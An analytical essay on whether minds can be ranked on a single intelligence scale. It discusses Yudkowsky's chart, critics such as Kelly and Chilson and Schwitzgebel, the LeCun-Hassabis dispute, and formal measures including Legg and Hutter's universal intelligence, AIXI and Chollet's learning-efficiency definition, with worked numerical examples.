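Scott Alexander had found Yudkowsky's chart convincing until he read Grace's evidence about game programs. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, he tries to reconcile the two. He likes mutational load as an explanation of why people differ, but he thinks it doesn't solve the main puzzle, because the gap between a mouse and an average person still seems immeasurably greater than the gap between an average person and Einstein.

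He next suggests, as Yudkowsky had, that human brains evolved for tasks other than chess and algebra. A brain that struggles with mental arithmetic does difficult calculations in milliseconds to catch a ball. He imagines a girl whose parents have locked her $5,000 gaming computer so that it only runs the building game Minecraft. When she needs a calculator, she builds one out of Minecraft blocks, and it does a couple of operations per second. Perhaps most of us play chess in a similarly indirect way, while grandmasters have found a way to use more of the brain's computing power. On this theory, people should differ widely at chess and algebra but much less at the things brains evolved to do.

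Alexander rejects the theory because of driving, which uses our native abilities to recognise objects and steer around them. In 2017 he had the impression that self-driving cars had been stuck for a while between the worst human drivers and the best, and he concluded that the human range must be wide there too. This seems a weak reason to reject the theory, because his examples of bad drivers are drunks and untrained kids. They show how much alcohol and lack of practice matter rather than how much sober, trained adults differ in ability.

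Another possibility is that machines only appear to spend a long time in the human range because they are far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others. Self-driving cars reacted faster than human drivers and never got lost, but they coped badly with ice or with animals running into the road. After the computer Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, people could still exploit weaknesses in chess programs, and a human and a computer together could outplay either alone. Alexander accepts all this but finds it surprising that the strengths and weaknesses so often average out to a level within the human range.

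So he considers giving up the chart. Perhaps humans are so far beyond every other animal that even a village idiot with many faults remains well above a chimpanzee, which leaves an enormous range for people to occupy. He illustrates this with an imaginary "Zoological IQ":

| Mind | Score | Points above the one before |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 10 | – |
| Chimpanzee | 20 | 10 |
| Village idiot | 50 | 30 |
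| Average person | 100 | 50 |
| Einstein | 200 | 100 |

On this scale, Einstein is 100 points above the average person, who is only 90 above the mouse. If an AI project starts at zero and gains four points a year, it reaches the chimpanzee's level after five years, the village idiot's after 12.5, the average person's after 25 and Einstein's after 50. It spends three-quarters of those 50 years inside the human range.

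Alexander invented these numbers, and, as with the other made-up scales, the long crossing follows from his choice of them. It also depends on the AI gaining the same number of points every year. If its score doubled every five years, it would go from 50 to 200 in ten years rather than 37.5. The example shows that a wide human range and a slow crossing are consistent with people being far above mice, which is all he needs to reconcile the two sides, but it isn't evidence that the range is that wide.

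He offers an analogy with whales as a partial explanation. Most of the variation in animal size is among whales, and by his account two kinds of blue whale differ more in absolute size than a bacterium and an elephant do. Once whales had a body that could grow and a niche where size was an advantage, they evolved into giants within a few million years. Human brainpower may follow the same pattern.

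If evolution raised intelligence that far in so little time, intelligence may be easy to scale up once the basic design exists, and progress may not be slow. Alexander compares it to the hydrogen bomb, which is very hard to invent but easy to make bigger by adding more hydrogen. He admits that this didn't match the AI of his day, when better chess programs and self-driving cars took a lot of work. He is not confident in the theory, but he can't think of another explanation for such a wide human range.

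### Learning and competence

Matthew Barnett, in *Two explanations for variation in human abilities* (2019), thinks both sides confuse how well people perform with how well they learn. He takes the distinction from Eric Drexler, who notes that we call a child intelligent for the capacity to learn and an expert intelligent for competence. Carlsen would beat Barnett at chess blindfolded, but Carlsen has played for several hours a day since he was five and Barnett has hardly played at all. A fairer comparison would be with people who have practised as much as Carlsen, and Barnett expects a much smaller spread among them. Humans and machines also compare differently on the two measures. The Go program AlphaGo reached the level of the champion Lee Sedol, but it needed about a hundred million games to do so, while Lee has played perhaps 50,000.

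Barnett's second explanation covers people who still can't learn calculus after trying their hardest. He borrows an analogy from AI Impacts, in which we break a different random part in each of a hundred identical machines, and some stop while others run as before. Barnett thinks that people without any "broken parts" would learn at extremely similar rates. He adds that no such people exist, which makes the claim hard to test. He also counts boredom and procrastination as broken parts. If every failure to learn counts as a broken part, it is nearly true by definition that people without broken parts learn at similar rates.

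Some readers thought Barnett had it backwards. One said that expert plumbers all do about equally good work, and that bright plumbers differ from dull ones in how quickly they become expert. Barnett answered that plumbing may have a low skill ceiling, unlike chess or Go. That seems right, and it means the result depends on when we compare people. If one apprentice needs two years to master the trade and another needs six, they will be far apart in skill after two years and equal after ten.

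Another reader suspected that Barnett had not spent much time with people who struggle to read or add. The reader argued that even if their difficulty is called a broken part, these people learn much more slowly than others, so the range of human learning ability is wide. More than a year later, Barnett weakened his thesis. He wrote that people with equal background and motivation still learn at highly unequal rates, but that learning rates differ less than performance does. This does not contradict AI Impacts' claim about performance.

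## The case against any single ordering

Both sides in the dispute over the human range place minds on a single scale and argue about the distances between them. Other critics object to the scale because they think minds differ in kind, so there is often no fact about which of two minds ranks higher.

### Living species are not rungs

William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell raised this objection about animals in *Scala Naturae* (1969), an attack on their colleagues in comparative psychology, the study of behaviour across species. Psychologists of the time wrote of a "phylogenetic scale" that rose from fish through reptiles, birds and rats to monkeys and humans. Hodos and Campbell traced this scale to Aristotle's ladder of nature, which lost its scientific basis once biologists accepted Darwin's theory. In that theory, the history of life is a branching tree, and every living species is at the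 tip of its own branch. Turtles, pigeons and rats are not successive stages of one lineage, so testing them in that order cannot by itself show how intelligence evolved.

Russ Dewey, in an online psychology textbook, criticizes the sequence rat, cat, monkey, human. Cats did not descend from rats, nor humans from chimpanzees. Each lineage has evolved separately for millions of years, and Dewey sees no reason to expect their abilities to form a smooth progression, in which a slightly smarter rat would think like a cat and a smart monkey would think like a dull human.

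Living species did not descend from one another, which is a good reason not to read the mouse and the chimpanzee on Yudkowsky's chart as early stages of Einstein, or as stages that a machine must pass through. We can still rank these animals by performance, just as we can rank rivers by length. In the 1960s the psychologist M. E. Bitterman found that turtles learned like fish on visual problems but not on spatial ones, while pigeons learned like fish on only one kind of visual problem. If the fish's way of learning was the worst, then fish, turtles and pigeons can be ranked on those problems.

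The psychologist Gary Greenberg, replying to Campbell and Hodos, wants to keep a modified ladder. He defends anagenesis, the idea that evolution brings improvement, and discusses complexity as a sign of it. He replaces the old scale with a series of "integrative levels" taken from the psychologist T. C. Schneirla. But we can't predict which of two animals will do better at a particular task just by knowing which is more complex.

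### Kelly's animals

*The AI Cargo Cult* (Kelly, 2017) extends the objection to machines. Kevin Kelly complains that technical people picture intelligence like loudness, as a single quantity that rises from small animals to geniuses and then to superhuman levels. He prefers a disk-shaped chart of evolution, with the earliest life at the centre and all living species around the rim. Humans are on the rim with cockroaches, clams and bacteria, and all of them have been evolving for the same three billion years.

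Species that have evolved for equally long need not be equally intelligent, so the disk doesn't rule out a ranking by ability. Kelly makes a better argument when he asks us to rank eight animals by intelligence, among them a squirrel, an octopus, a gorilla and a parrot. He says we have no evidence for any such order, only many different measures of many types of thinking. By his account, a squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns. No person can do that, though squirrels are much worse than people at other things.

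Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase, but he also predicts that no single machine will do everything people do better than people do it. A machine that proved this prediction wrong would be smarter than humans in an obvious sense. So the phrase has at least one meaning, and Kelly is really claiming that no machine will ever fit it.

He bases the prediction on trade-offs. A Swiss army knife does many jobs, none of them very well, and he thinks the same is true of minds. After two centuries of industry, machines as a class can run faster, lift more and cut better than people, but no single machine can beat an average person at everything they do.

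Trade-offs limit what a mind can do with a fixed amount of resources, but a machine may have far more resources than a person. Suppose a person has 100 units of brainpower and divides them equally among 20 tasks, giving each task 5. A machine with 10,000 units can put 500 into each task. It will lose at chess to a program that puts all 10,000 into chess, but it can still surpass the person.

### Any score depends on the weights

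The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, make the case more carefully. They build on the work of Susan Schneider, a philosopher who rejects the common assumption that AI will progress in a straight line from narrow programs to human level and then to superintelligence. Their reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. "Human level" is a bad unit of intelligence, because it is shifting, vague and centred on one species.
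2. A better definition of intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence.
3. There are a great many goals and environments, and a mind can do well in some and badly in others.
4. To get a single score, someone has to sort the goals and environments into types and give each type a weight. No way of doing this is uniquely right.
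5. So any single score is partly a product of its maker's choices.

The human standard shifts because people lower their opinion of a task once machines can do it, as they did with chess. It is also vague because nobody has agreed how to weigh the huge amount of text a program has learned from against its weaknesses elsewhere. Chilson and Schwitzgebel ask why apes shouldn't be the standard, since they presumably have general intelligence too, despite being bad at spelling. People are good at learning languages but bad at logical reasoning about abstract propositions, so we might not look so general on a test chosen by apes or machines.

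Our range of abilities is narrower than it feels. We can't sense electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in our heads, and most of our plans would fail on the sea bed. A language model on an unpowered server in the desert would achieve nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that calling it unintelligent for that reason would be as unfair as a dolphin blaming us for our poor skills in its environment.

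This example shows how the fourth step works. The scores out of ten for the three abilities are invented, and each of the last three columns adds them up using a different set of weights.

| Mind | Recalling facts | Written problems | Handling objects | Total, equal weights | Total, facts count double | Total, objects count triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 4 | 6 | 9 | 19 | 23 | 37 |
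| Chimpanzee | 1 | 1 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 23 |
| Language model | 9 | 8 | 1 | 18 | 27 | 20 |

The person scores higher than the chimpanzee on all three abilities, so the person's total is higher under any positive weights. But the order of the person and the language model depends on the weights. The person leads by one point when the weights are equal, and the model leads by four when facts count double. If the weights for facts, problems and objects are a, b and c, the person leads whenever 8c is greater than 5a + 2b. The chimpanzee also beats the language model if handling objects counts triple.

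We can get the same reversal without changing any weights. Suppose we split "recalling facts" into recalling history and recalling science, and the person scores 4 on each while the model scores 9 on each. With equal weights on the four abilities, the model now leads 27 to 23. So the ranking depends as much on how we list the abilities as on how we weight them.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also consider more elaborate formulas, in which doing very badly at one important task lowers the whole score. Multiplying the three scores, for example, gives the person 216, the model 72 and the chimpanzee 7. The model falls well below the person because it has only one point for handling objects. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that if one formula gives a mind an intelligence of 3.56, another formula about as plausible will always give it a very different number.

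That is true of the numbers but not always of the order. The person ranks above the chimpanzee under every formula in which doing better at something raises the score.

### When nearly all weightings agree

One lost contest is enough to break dominance. Suppose we add climbing to the list, and the chimpanzee beats the person at it by one point. Neither now dominates the other. But with equal weights on the other three abilities, the chimpanzee leads only if climbing counts more than ten times as much as each of them. If every way of dividing the weight among the four abilities counts equally, the chimpanzee wins under one division in 72, or about 1.4%. By the same method, the person beats the language model on the original three abilities under 49% of divisions.

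These percentages depend on the list of abilities, so they are only rough. Still, an ordering that only odd weights can reverse is much firmer than one that small adjustments can change. The siblings in Yudkowsky and Soares's example have the firmer kind of ordering, since one is better at two thousand things and the other at one. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that such cases exist, saying that chess machines and self-driving cars are narrow compared with us "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". Their argument therefore works best against exact scores and against rankings of minds with very different strengths.

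Weights also needn't be arbitrary once someone has a purpose. A law firm choosing between a person and a language model knows roughly how much it cares about recalling facts and how little about handling objects. It can rank the two for its own work, and a removal company can rank them the other way round without contradicting it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel can allow this, since they treat general intelligence as relative to the goals and environments of interest. They reject a ranking meant to hold regardless of purpose, though some computer scientists claim that mathematics supplies the weights for one.

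Another way to avoid weighting tasks would be to find one real capacity behind performance at many of them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that it exists. They cite the psychologist Howard Gardner, who argued that people come prepared for a variety of specific intellectual operations. They see no clear reason, for example, to treat human vision, which takes very complex processing, as part of the same ability as solving word puzzles. The general factor that psychologists find in test scores is evidence against their view, at least among people.

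Even when the order of three minds is certain, the distances between them can depend on the weights. Suppose a physicist scores 8 for facts, 10 for written problems and 9 for objects. The physicist dominates the person in the table, who dominates the chimpanzee. With equal weights their totals are 27, 19 and 9, so the gap between the two humans is 0.8 times the gap between the person and the chimpanzee. If almost all the weight is on facts, the gap between the humans is about a third larger than the gap between the person and the chimpanzee. If almost all of it is on handling objects, the gap between the humans nearly disappears.

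If the weighting argument is right, we should doubt both the spacing of Yudkowsky's chart and the opposite claim, that the human range is large in general. Either may be true of a stated set of tasks. The same goes for predictions that intelligence will grow exponentially. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that such predictions assume an order, but they also assume an interval scale. On an exponential curve, each year's gain is larger than the last by the same factor, and we can't compare the sizes of gains without such a scale.

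### Superintelligence without a scale

The concept of superintelligence holds up better than the chart, because its usual definitions don't mention distances between minds. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 of an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Apart from the word "far", this only requires the machine to be better than every human at every intellectual activity. Bostrom's definition is a little weaker, requiring superiority in virtually all domains of interest, but it doesn't need a total order of minds either. A machine that scored 10 for everything in the table would outrank the person whatever weights we chose.

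Bostrom's "domains of interest" are presumably the ones that interest people, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel distrust standards based on human interests. The bias seems harmless here, because the question is whether a machine would surpass us at the things we care about. Bostrom's "virtually all" is vague, and people could argue about whether a machine that beat us in 90 domains out of 100 would qualify, though they would have much less to argue about if it beat us in 99.

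Chilson and Schwitzgebel's other disagreement is about what will happen. They think we are much more likely to get what Schneider calls "hyperintelligence" than a general superintelligence. Her category includes "savant systems", which are superhuman at some things and worse than people at others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages as long as machines and people have different architectures.

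A difference in architecture is a good reason to expect a machine's abilities to be uneven, but a weaker reason to expect its worst abilities to stay below ours. A machine that scores 12, 30 and 100 on three tasks has very uneven abilities, yet it outscores a person who gets 10 on each. To show that people will keep an advantage, someone would have to name a task at which machines can't catch up and explain why they can't.

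If abilities are uneven, a machine may also surpass us without ever being our equal. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the linear view to climbing a mountain. Climbers may take different paths to the summit, but all pass the three-quarter mark. On that view, any machine that starts below us and ends above us must at some point have been our equal overall. They reply that there is no well-defined summit or three-quarter mark.

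Suppose a person scores 10 on each of two abilities, while a machine scores 3 and 30. Neither outscores the other on both. If the machine then improves from 3 to 12 on its weaker ability, it outscores the person on both, but its abilities never looked like a person's. Schneider warns that anyone who waits for AI to act just like us before expecting superintelligence might be caught off guard.

### Uneven minds can still be general

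Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that no person would notice, and an image-recognition program will mislabel it. People often take strange mistakes like this as proof that a machine has no real intelligence. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded in 2015 that such programs had not learned the true concepts behind the labels, and compared them to a Potemkin village, a row of fake house fronts. Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer the explanation of Ilyas and colleagues (2019), whose experiments suggest that the programs respond consistently to features of the images that people can't see.

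Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that if intelligence were a single scale, one mistake no human would make, like taking a strawberry for a toy poodle, would place a machine far below us. If intelligence has many dimensions, the mistake shows only that the machine has a blind spot. Our own blind spots make us fall for optical illusions, but nobody concludes from this that we lack general intelligence.

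Success at one kind of task is a poor guide to overall capability. Language models have scored above the human average on IQ tests, but the general factor found in people's scores may not extend to machines.

The defence is limited, though, because Chilson and Schwitzgebel define general intelligence by the range of goals and environments in which a mind succeeds. Every failure narrows that range a little, and enough failures would show that a machine is not very general. Some failures also matter more than others. A clerk who can't recognise a strawberry may still do the job well, but one who often misreads dates will make many other mistakes as a result.

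The cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths argues in The Guardian's *Will human minds still be special in an age of AI?* (2026) that it is a mistake to imagine intelligence as something like height, with machines about to overtake us. People have short lives, limited experience and one body each, and he thinks these limits forced us to become good at finding patterns efficiently and at cooperating with each other. Machines work under different limits, so we should expect them to be good at different things.

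AlphaGo and Lee Sedol fit this description. AlphaGo played about two thousand times as many games as Lee had before it reached his level. If playing Go and learning it from few games count as separate abilities, even a later version that always beat Lee would not dominate him. Griffiths' account explains how people came to learn efficiently, but it doesn't show that machines can't. Engineers could try to build an efficient learner for another reason, such as saving money on training.

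### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025, two of the best-known people in AI argued in public about whether general intelligence exists. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, started the argument in *EP20* (2025), an episode of the podcast The Information Bottleneck released on 15 December. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said that human intelligence is highly specialised and that its generality is an illusion. He gave the example of chess, which he said people are terrible at because they have too little memory to search all the branching sequences of moves.

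Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. But he argued that the brain could in theory learn anything computable, because it is approximately a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. He also found it amazing that people invented chess with brains that had evolved for hunting and gathering.

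LeCun and three co-authors answered Hassabis two months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that people have neither universal intelligence nor the general kind that Hassabis described. They say Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, since it is no longer hard to write a program that plays much better. They add that people, with finite time, memory and attention, can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

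The number of possible problems is enormous, but this doesn't show that people are more specialised than any other finite mind. Suppose that solving a problem means giving the right yes-or-no answer for every combination of n yes-or-no inputs. There are 2ⁿ combinations, so there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ different problems. With ten inputs, that number has 309 digits. Most of these problems have no pattern at all, and the only way for a person or a machine to master one is to memorise something about as long as the full list of answers.

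Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It implies that no single method is best for every problem. For example, a learner sees the answers to two yes-or-no questions and has to guess the answer to a third. If every pattern of three answers is equally likely, the third answer is yes half the time whatever the first two were, so any learner, however intelligent, will be right half the time.

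This result supports the weighting argument. If we give every possible problem the same weight, all learners tie, so any ranking of learners has to favour some problems over others. But the result also makes equal weights look like a strange choice. In the actual world the past is some guide to the future, and favouring problems where that holds doesn't seem arbitrary in the way that favouring spelling does.

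Much of the disagreement between Hassabis and LeCun comes from their different uses of "general". Hassabis means what a mind could learn with unlimited time and memory, and LeCun means what it can learn with the time and memory it has. Kelly had objected in 2017 that computers are equivalent only if they have unlimited time and memory, which no real mind has. Hassabis' sense also doesn't help rank minds, because a cheap laptop is approximately a Turing machine too.

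Goldfeder, LeCun and their colleagues still rank people and machines, but one task at a time. They want researchers to stop aiming for general intelligence and aim instead for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which they define as intelligence that can learn to exceed humans at anything important we can do, and can also do things we can't. A machine that had learned all those things would outperform people on every important task, though LeCun and his colleagues wouldn't call it general.

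## Attempts to define one measure for every mind

If every total score depends on how we weight the tasks, perhaps we can choose the weights mathematically. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed a formula meant to do this for people, dogs, flies and machines. They condensed a large collection of definitions into the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Because goals can't be explained to a dog, they expressed every goal as a reward, as animal trainers do.

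### Universal intelligence

The score of a mind is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in the set E.

- π is the mind, or "agent". The formula treats it purely as a rule that gives the probability of each action after everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward in return.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
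- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The programming language in which we count the bits is called the reference machine.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence, which lies between 0 and 1.

One of their example environments is a playground slide. In each round, an agent at the bottom can rest for a small reward or climb for none. If it climbs, it slides down in the next round and receives sixteen times that round's reward for resting. Rewards halve every round, which keeps the total finite. An agent that always rests collects a total of 1/16, while one that alternates between climbing and sliding collects 1/3.

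An environment's weight halves with each extra bit in its program. The weights have to be uneven, because equal weights on an infinite list can't add up to one. Legg and Hutter favour short programs because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. If an IQ test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, followed by 58, but answering 58 earns no marks.

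*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. I think the razor tells us which explanation to believe, but doesn't by itself show that success in a simple world should count for more than success in a complicated one.

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that weighting environments by program length makes an agent's score depend almost entirely on those with programs of 100 bits or fewer, although almost all environments need longer programs. An environment that needs 1,000 bits has a weight of about one in 10³⁰¹. If Einstein outdid the village idiot only in a few thousand such environments, their scores would be practically the same, and we could learn nothing about their brains from that.

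The formula ranks simple programs sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores low. An agent that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after each observation scores higher, and higher still if it remembers more of the past or plans a step ahead. The chess computer Deep Blue ranks below the table-based agent because it can only play chess. It is unclear where a person would rank. Legg and Hutter point out that much of the brain is specialised for handling input from our own senses, and they wonder whether people would score much higher than some learning programs.

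AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined earlier, ranks highest. Suppose an environment is drawn at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and the agent is placed in it without being told which one it is. The agent's average reward over such draws is its universal intelligence, apart from a constant factor. AIXI starts with these probabilities as its beliefs, revises them after each observation, and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No other agent can do better on average, because AIXI is defined to make the best choice given those probabilities.

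AIXI comes first because Legg and Hutter derived their measure from an earlier ordering of agents that Hutter had built to match AIXI's equations. No program can find the shortest description of every environment, so no computer could run AIXI or calculate a mind's exact score.

### Two agents and two languages

K depends on the programming language, and so do the weights. Suppose there are only three environments. "Steady" rewards an agent for pressing the same button every time, "Alternating" for switching buttons, and "Maze" for finding a way out. In one language, the shortest programs for Steady, Alternating and Maze are 1, 2 and 3 bits long. A second language has a one-bit command for mazes, so the lengths are 3, 2 and 1.

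| Environment | Weight, first language | Weight, second language | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Alternating | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Maze | 1/8 | 1/2 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

In the first language, A scores 0.9/2 + 0.5/4 + 0.1/8, or about 0.59, and B scores 0.33. In the second, A scores 0.29 and B scores 0.55, so B ranks as more intelligent even though neither agent's behavior has changed.

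Legg and Hutter knew that this could happen, but say that a theorem about program length gives some protection. If an interpreter that translates one language into another is c bits long, then no program has to grow by more than c bits, and no weight can shrink by more than a factor of 2^c. In the example, c is 2 and the weights change by up to a factor of 4. An interpreter of 100 bits would be tiny compared with a program a million bits long, but it would allow a weight to change by a factor of about 10³⁰.

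### Rigging the score

Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the choice of language can make almost any agent score very high or very low.

The choice of language can make AIXI score close to zero. Suppose the version of AIXI built on some ordinary language presses the left button first. One possible environment never rewards an agent whose first press was left and always gives every other agent the full reward. A language can be designed in which this environment has such a short program that it takes 99.9% of the weight. Under that weighting, this version of AIXI scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts with a different button scores at least 0.999.

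The opposite trick works for any agent that a computer can run. It uses an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows a chosen rule and gives no more reward once the agent breaks it. With enough weight on that environment, the rule scores as close to the maximum as we like, even if the rule is to do nothing. An AIXI built on such a language would also follow the rule, and because it would never try anything else, it would never learn that breaking the rule did not actually end the rewards. Leike and Hutter give the example of a rule that predicts every third digit of a sequence correctly. AIXI would then be right a third of the time, less often than an agent that guessed at random.

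Dominance doesn't help rank minds either, because Leike and Hutter prove that no agent dominates any other across all computable environments. Whenever two agents would act differently, some environment forever rewards the first one's choice and punishes the second's. A ranking that counts every environment therefore depends entirely on the weights given to each one. Hutter had earlier proved that nothing dominates AIXI, but that is true of every agent. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) had already pointed out that agents which start with knowledge of the Earth would beat AIXI there, and that nobody would want AIXI to drive their car.

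Such peculiar languages are hard to exclude, because nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Legg and Hutter had suggested allowing only simple reference machines, and they expected that switching between two simple ones would matter little for highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter agree that the languages in their proofs are unnatural. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to find a natural choice by looking at how easily different machines simulate each other, but he proved that his method gives no answer. We could require a short interpreter to and from some standard language, but as Leike points out in his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), someone then has to choose the standard. The requirement may not even exclude the worst cases, because "do nothing" is a very short rule and a language rigged to favour it may need only a short interpreter.

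Requiring symmetry might prevent a measure from rating an agent that ignores rewards as highly intelligent. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (Alexander, Du and colleagues, 2023) studies measures that treat rewards and punishments symmetrically. If an agent scores 0.3, then an agent that reacts to rewards as the first reacts to punishments, and vice versa, scores −0.3. An agent that ignores both is unchanged by this swap, so it must score zero. Symmetry still leaves plenty of room to favour one reward-seeking agent over another.

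Others reply that the choice of language matters less as evidence comes in. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, discusses this reply for ideal predictors, whose forecasts converge even if they start with different languages. He doubts that the reply is compatible with approximations a computer could run. An agent's evidence can also depend on its actions. A weather forecaster sees tomorrow's weather whatever they predict, but an agent that never opens a door gets no evidence about the room behind it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that extra exploration eases this problem for AIXI. This improves the agent, but its score still depends on someone's choice of weights.

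The practical reply seems to me the best one. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, built a prototype test by picking one simple reference machine, generating environments from random programs and running several learning programs in them. The test ranked the learning programs in roughly the order specialists would expect, and small changes to the set-up made little difference. This is good evidence that the measure can be useful for comparing learning programs, but it isn't evidence that the chosen machine is right for ranking a person against a chimpanzee.

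Alexander and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, any measure of this kind equals performance in one particular environment, up to a constant factor. That environment is a blend of all the others according to their weights. We can therefore put all minds in a total order, but the order only ranks their performance in a single strange environment, which changes with the weights.

### No free lunch

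The "no free lunch" theorem, which LeCun and his colleagues cite, shows that we can't avoid choosing by giving every problem the same weight. It applies to search as well as learning.

If each of three boxes may or may not hold a prize, there are eight possible arrangements. A searcher who may open two boxes will find at least one prize in six of the eight, whichever two they choose. Using the contents of the first box to choose the second doesn't help, and a searcher trying to avoid prizes finds them just as often. When all arrangements count equally, every search method performs equally well.

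Any measure that separates minds has to favour some problems, and Legg and Hutter's favours those with short programs. Some critics said that the no-free-lunch theorem made universal intelligence impossible. Legg and Hutter correctly answered that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure, because it doesn't weight all problems equally. But they also list "unbiased" among the measure's virtues, and no measure that ranks minds can be unbiased in this sense, so each needs a reason for its bias.

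### Hitting a small target

Yudkowsky proposed a different kind of measure in a 2008 essay, *Measuring Optimization Power*. He starts from what a mind is trying to achieve. List all the possible outcomes, rank them by how much the mind would like them, and count how many are at least as good as the one it got. The optimization power in bits is

log₂ (number of possible outcomes / number at least as good).

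An outcome among the best 1 in 1,024 scores 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2 to the tenth power. Opening a lock with 1,024 combinations on the first try scores 10 bits, and opening two such locks, each on the first try, scores 20. Each extra bit halves the size of the target, which gives the scale regular steps, much as Elo's formula does for chess.

However, the size of a target is an unreliable guide to how hard it is to hit. A child who types "strawberry" has picked one of all possible ten-letter strings, which counts as 47 bits. A mathematician who correctly answers yes or no to a famous open question has picked one of two answers, which counts as one bit.

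The score also depends on how we list the outcomes. If the only outcomes are "open" and "closed", the person at the lock scores one bit rather than ten. We also need to know what the mind wants, which is easy enough in chess but harder for a chimpanzee or a language model. Since a mind may achieve a powerful result by using enormous resources, Yudkowsky suggested measuring intelligence as optimization power divided by the resources used. That still measures only one achievement, and scoring a whole mind would again require deciding how much weight to give achievements in different areas.

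### Learning from little

François Chollet, an AI researcher, thinks measures like these assess the wrong thing. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that developers can produce skill at any task they know in advance by building in the answers or supplying unlimited training data. A high score may therefore reflect the developers' intelligence rather than the machine's. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how unfamiliar the test was.

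For each task, his formula is roughly

value × skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience),

averaged over the ways the training might go and then over a stated set of tasks. "Skill" is the level the system has to reach. "Generalization difficulty" runs from 0 to 1 and is the share of a good solution that the system couldn't have taken from its starting knowledge and the simplest solution to its training problems. "Priors" are the share of a solution that was already in the system at the start, and "experience" is the relevant new information it then received.

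Suppose two learners both start with priors of 0.2 and reach the same skill at a task of difficulty 0.5. The quick one needed experience of 0.3, so its score is 0.5/(0.2 + 0.3), or 1. The slow one had to see the same information repeatedly, which brought its experience to 1.8, so its score is 0.5/(0.2 + 1.8), or 0.25. By this measure, the quick learner is four times as intelligent as the slow one, although they now perform equally well.

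Chollet's measure marks AlphaGo down heavily for needing far more games than Lee Sedol, but a fair comparison would also have to count everything Lee brought to the game from evolution and from life. The measure would give a very low score to a machine that already knew how to do every human job, because it would have nothing left to learn. That is reasonable for measuring learning, but wrong for measuring how far a machine's achievements exceed ours.

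Chollet rejects a single absolute scale for all minds, including the one Legg and Hutter proposed. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. A very fit person can run, swim and climb, but couldn't survive on Venus. Our minds are specialised in the same way. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple program at finding the longest route. So he ties his measure to tasks that matter to people, and says the value we place on each task is subjective.

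Chollet also measures difficulty, priors and experience by the lengths of shortest programs. These lengths again depend on a reference machine, and nobody can calculate them exactly, so the formula is a guide for test designers. For a fair comparison, he further requires that both systems be able to learn the same tasks and reach the same level of skill. We could compare how efficiently people and chimpanzees learn to open a puzzle box, but not how efficiently they learn calculus, because no chimpanzee can learn it.

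Chollet doesn't claim that learning efficiency is the one true definition of intelligence, and some sympathetic readers agree. A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that our broad notion of intelligence can be reduced to learning efficiency, but grants that efficient learning is a sign of it. The ARC-AGI tests apply the definition through visual puzzles that people find easy. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a test may measure only a talent for one class of puzzle.

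### One test for different kinds of mind

In the late 1990s José Hernández-Orallo, a Spanish computer scientist, devised the C-Test, which uses letter sequences like those in IQ tests but calculates how complex each one is. He made this calculation possible by counting the running time as well as the length of a program that generates the sequence. The sequence a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9 and continues with m. The sequence a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12 and continues with g, because it alternates between a series that runs backwards through the alphabet and one that skips forwards. Each question has one answer that is clearly simpler than the rest, which makes the choice of reference machine less important. Legg and Hutter thought people's results on the test looked reasonable, but their main criticism was that it tests prediction without action.

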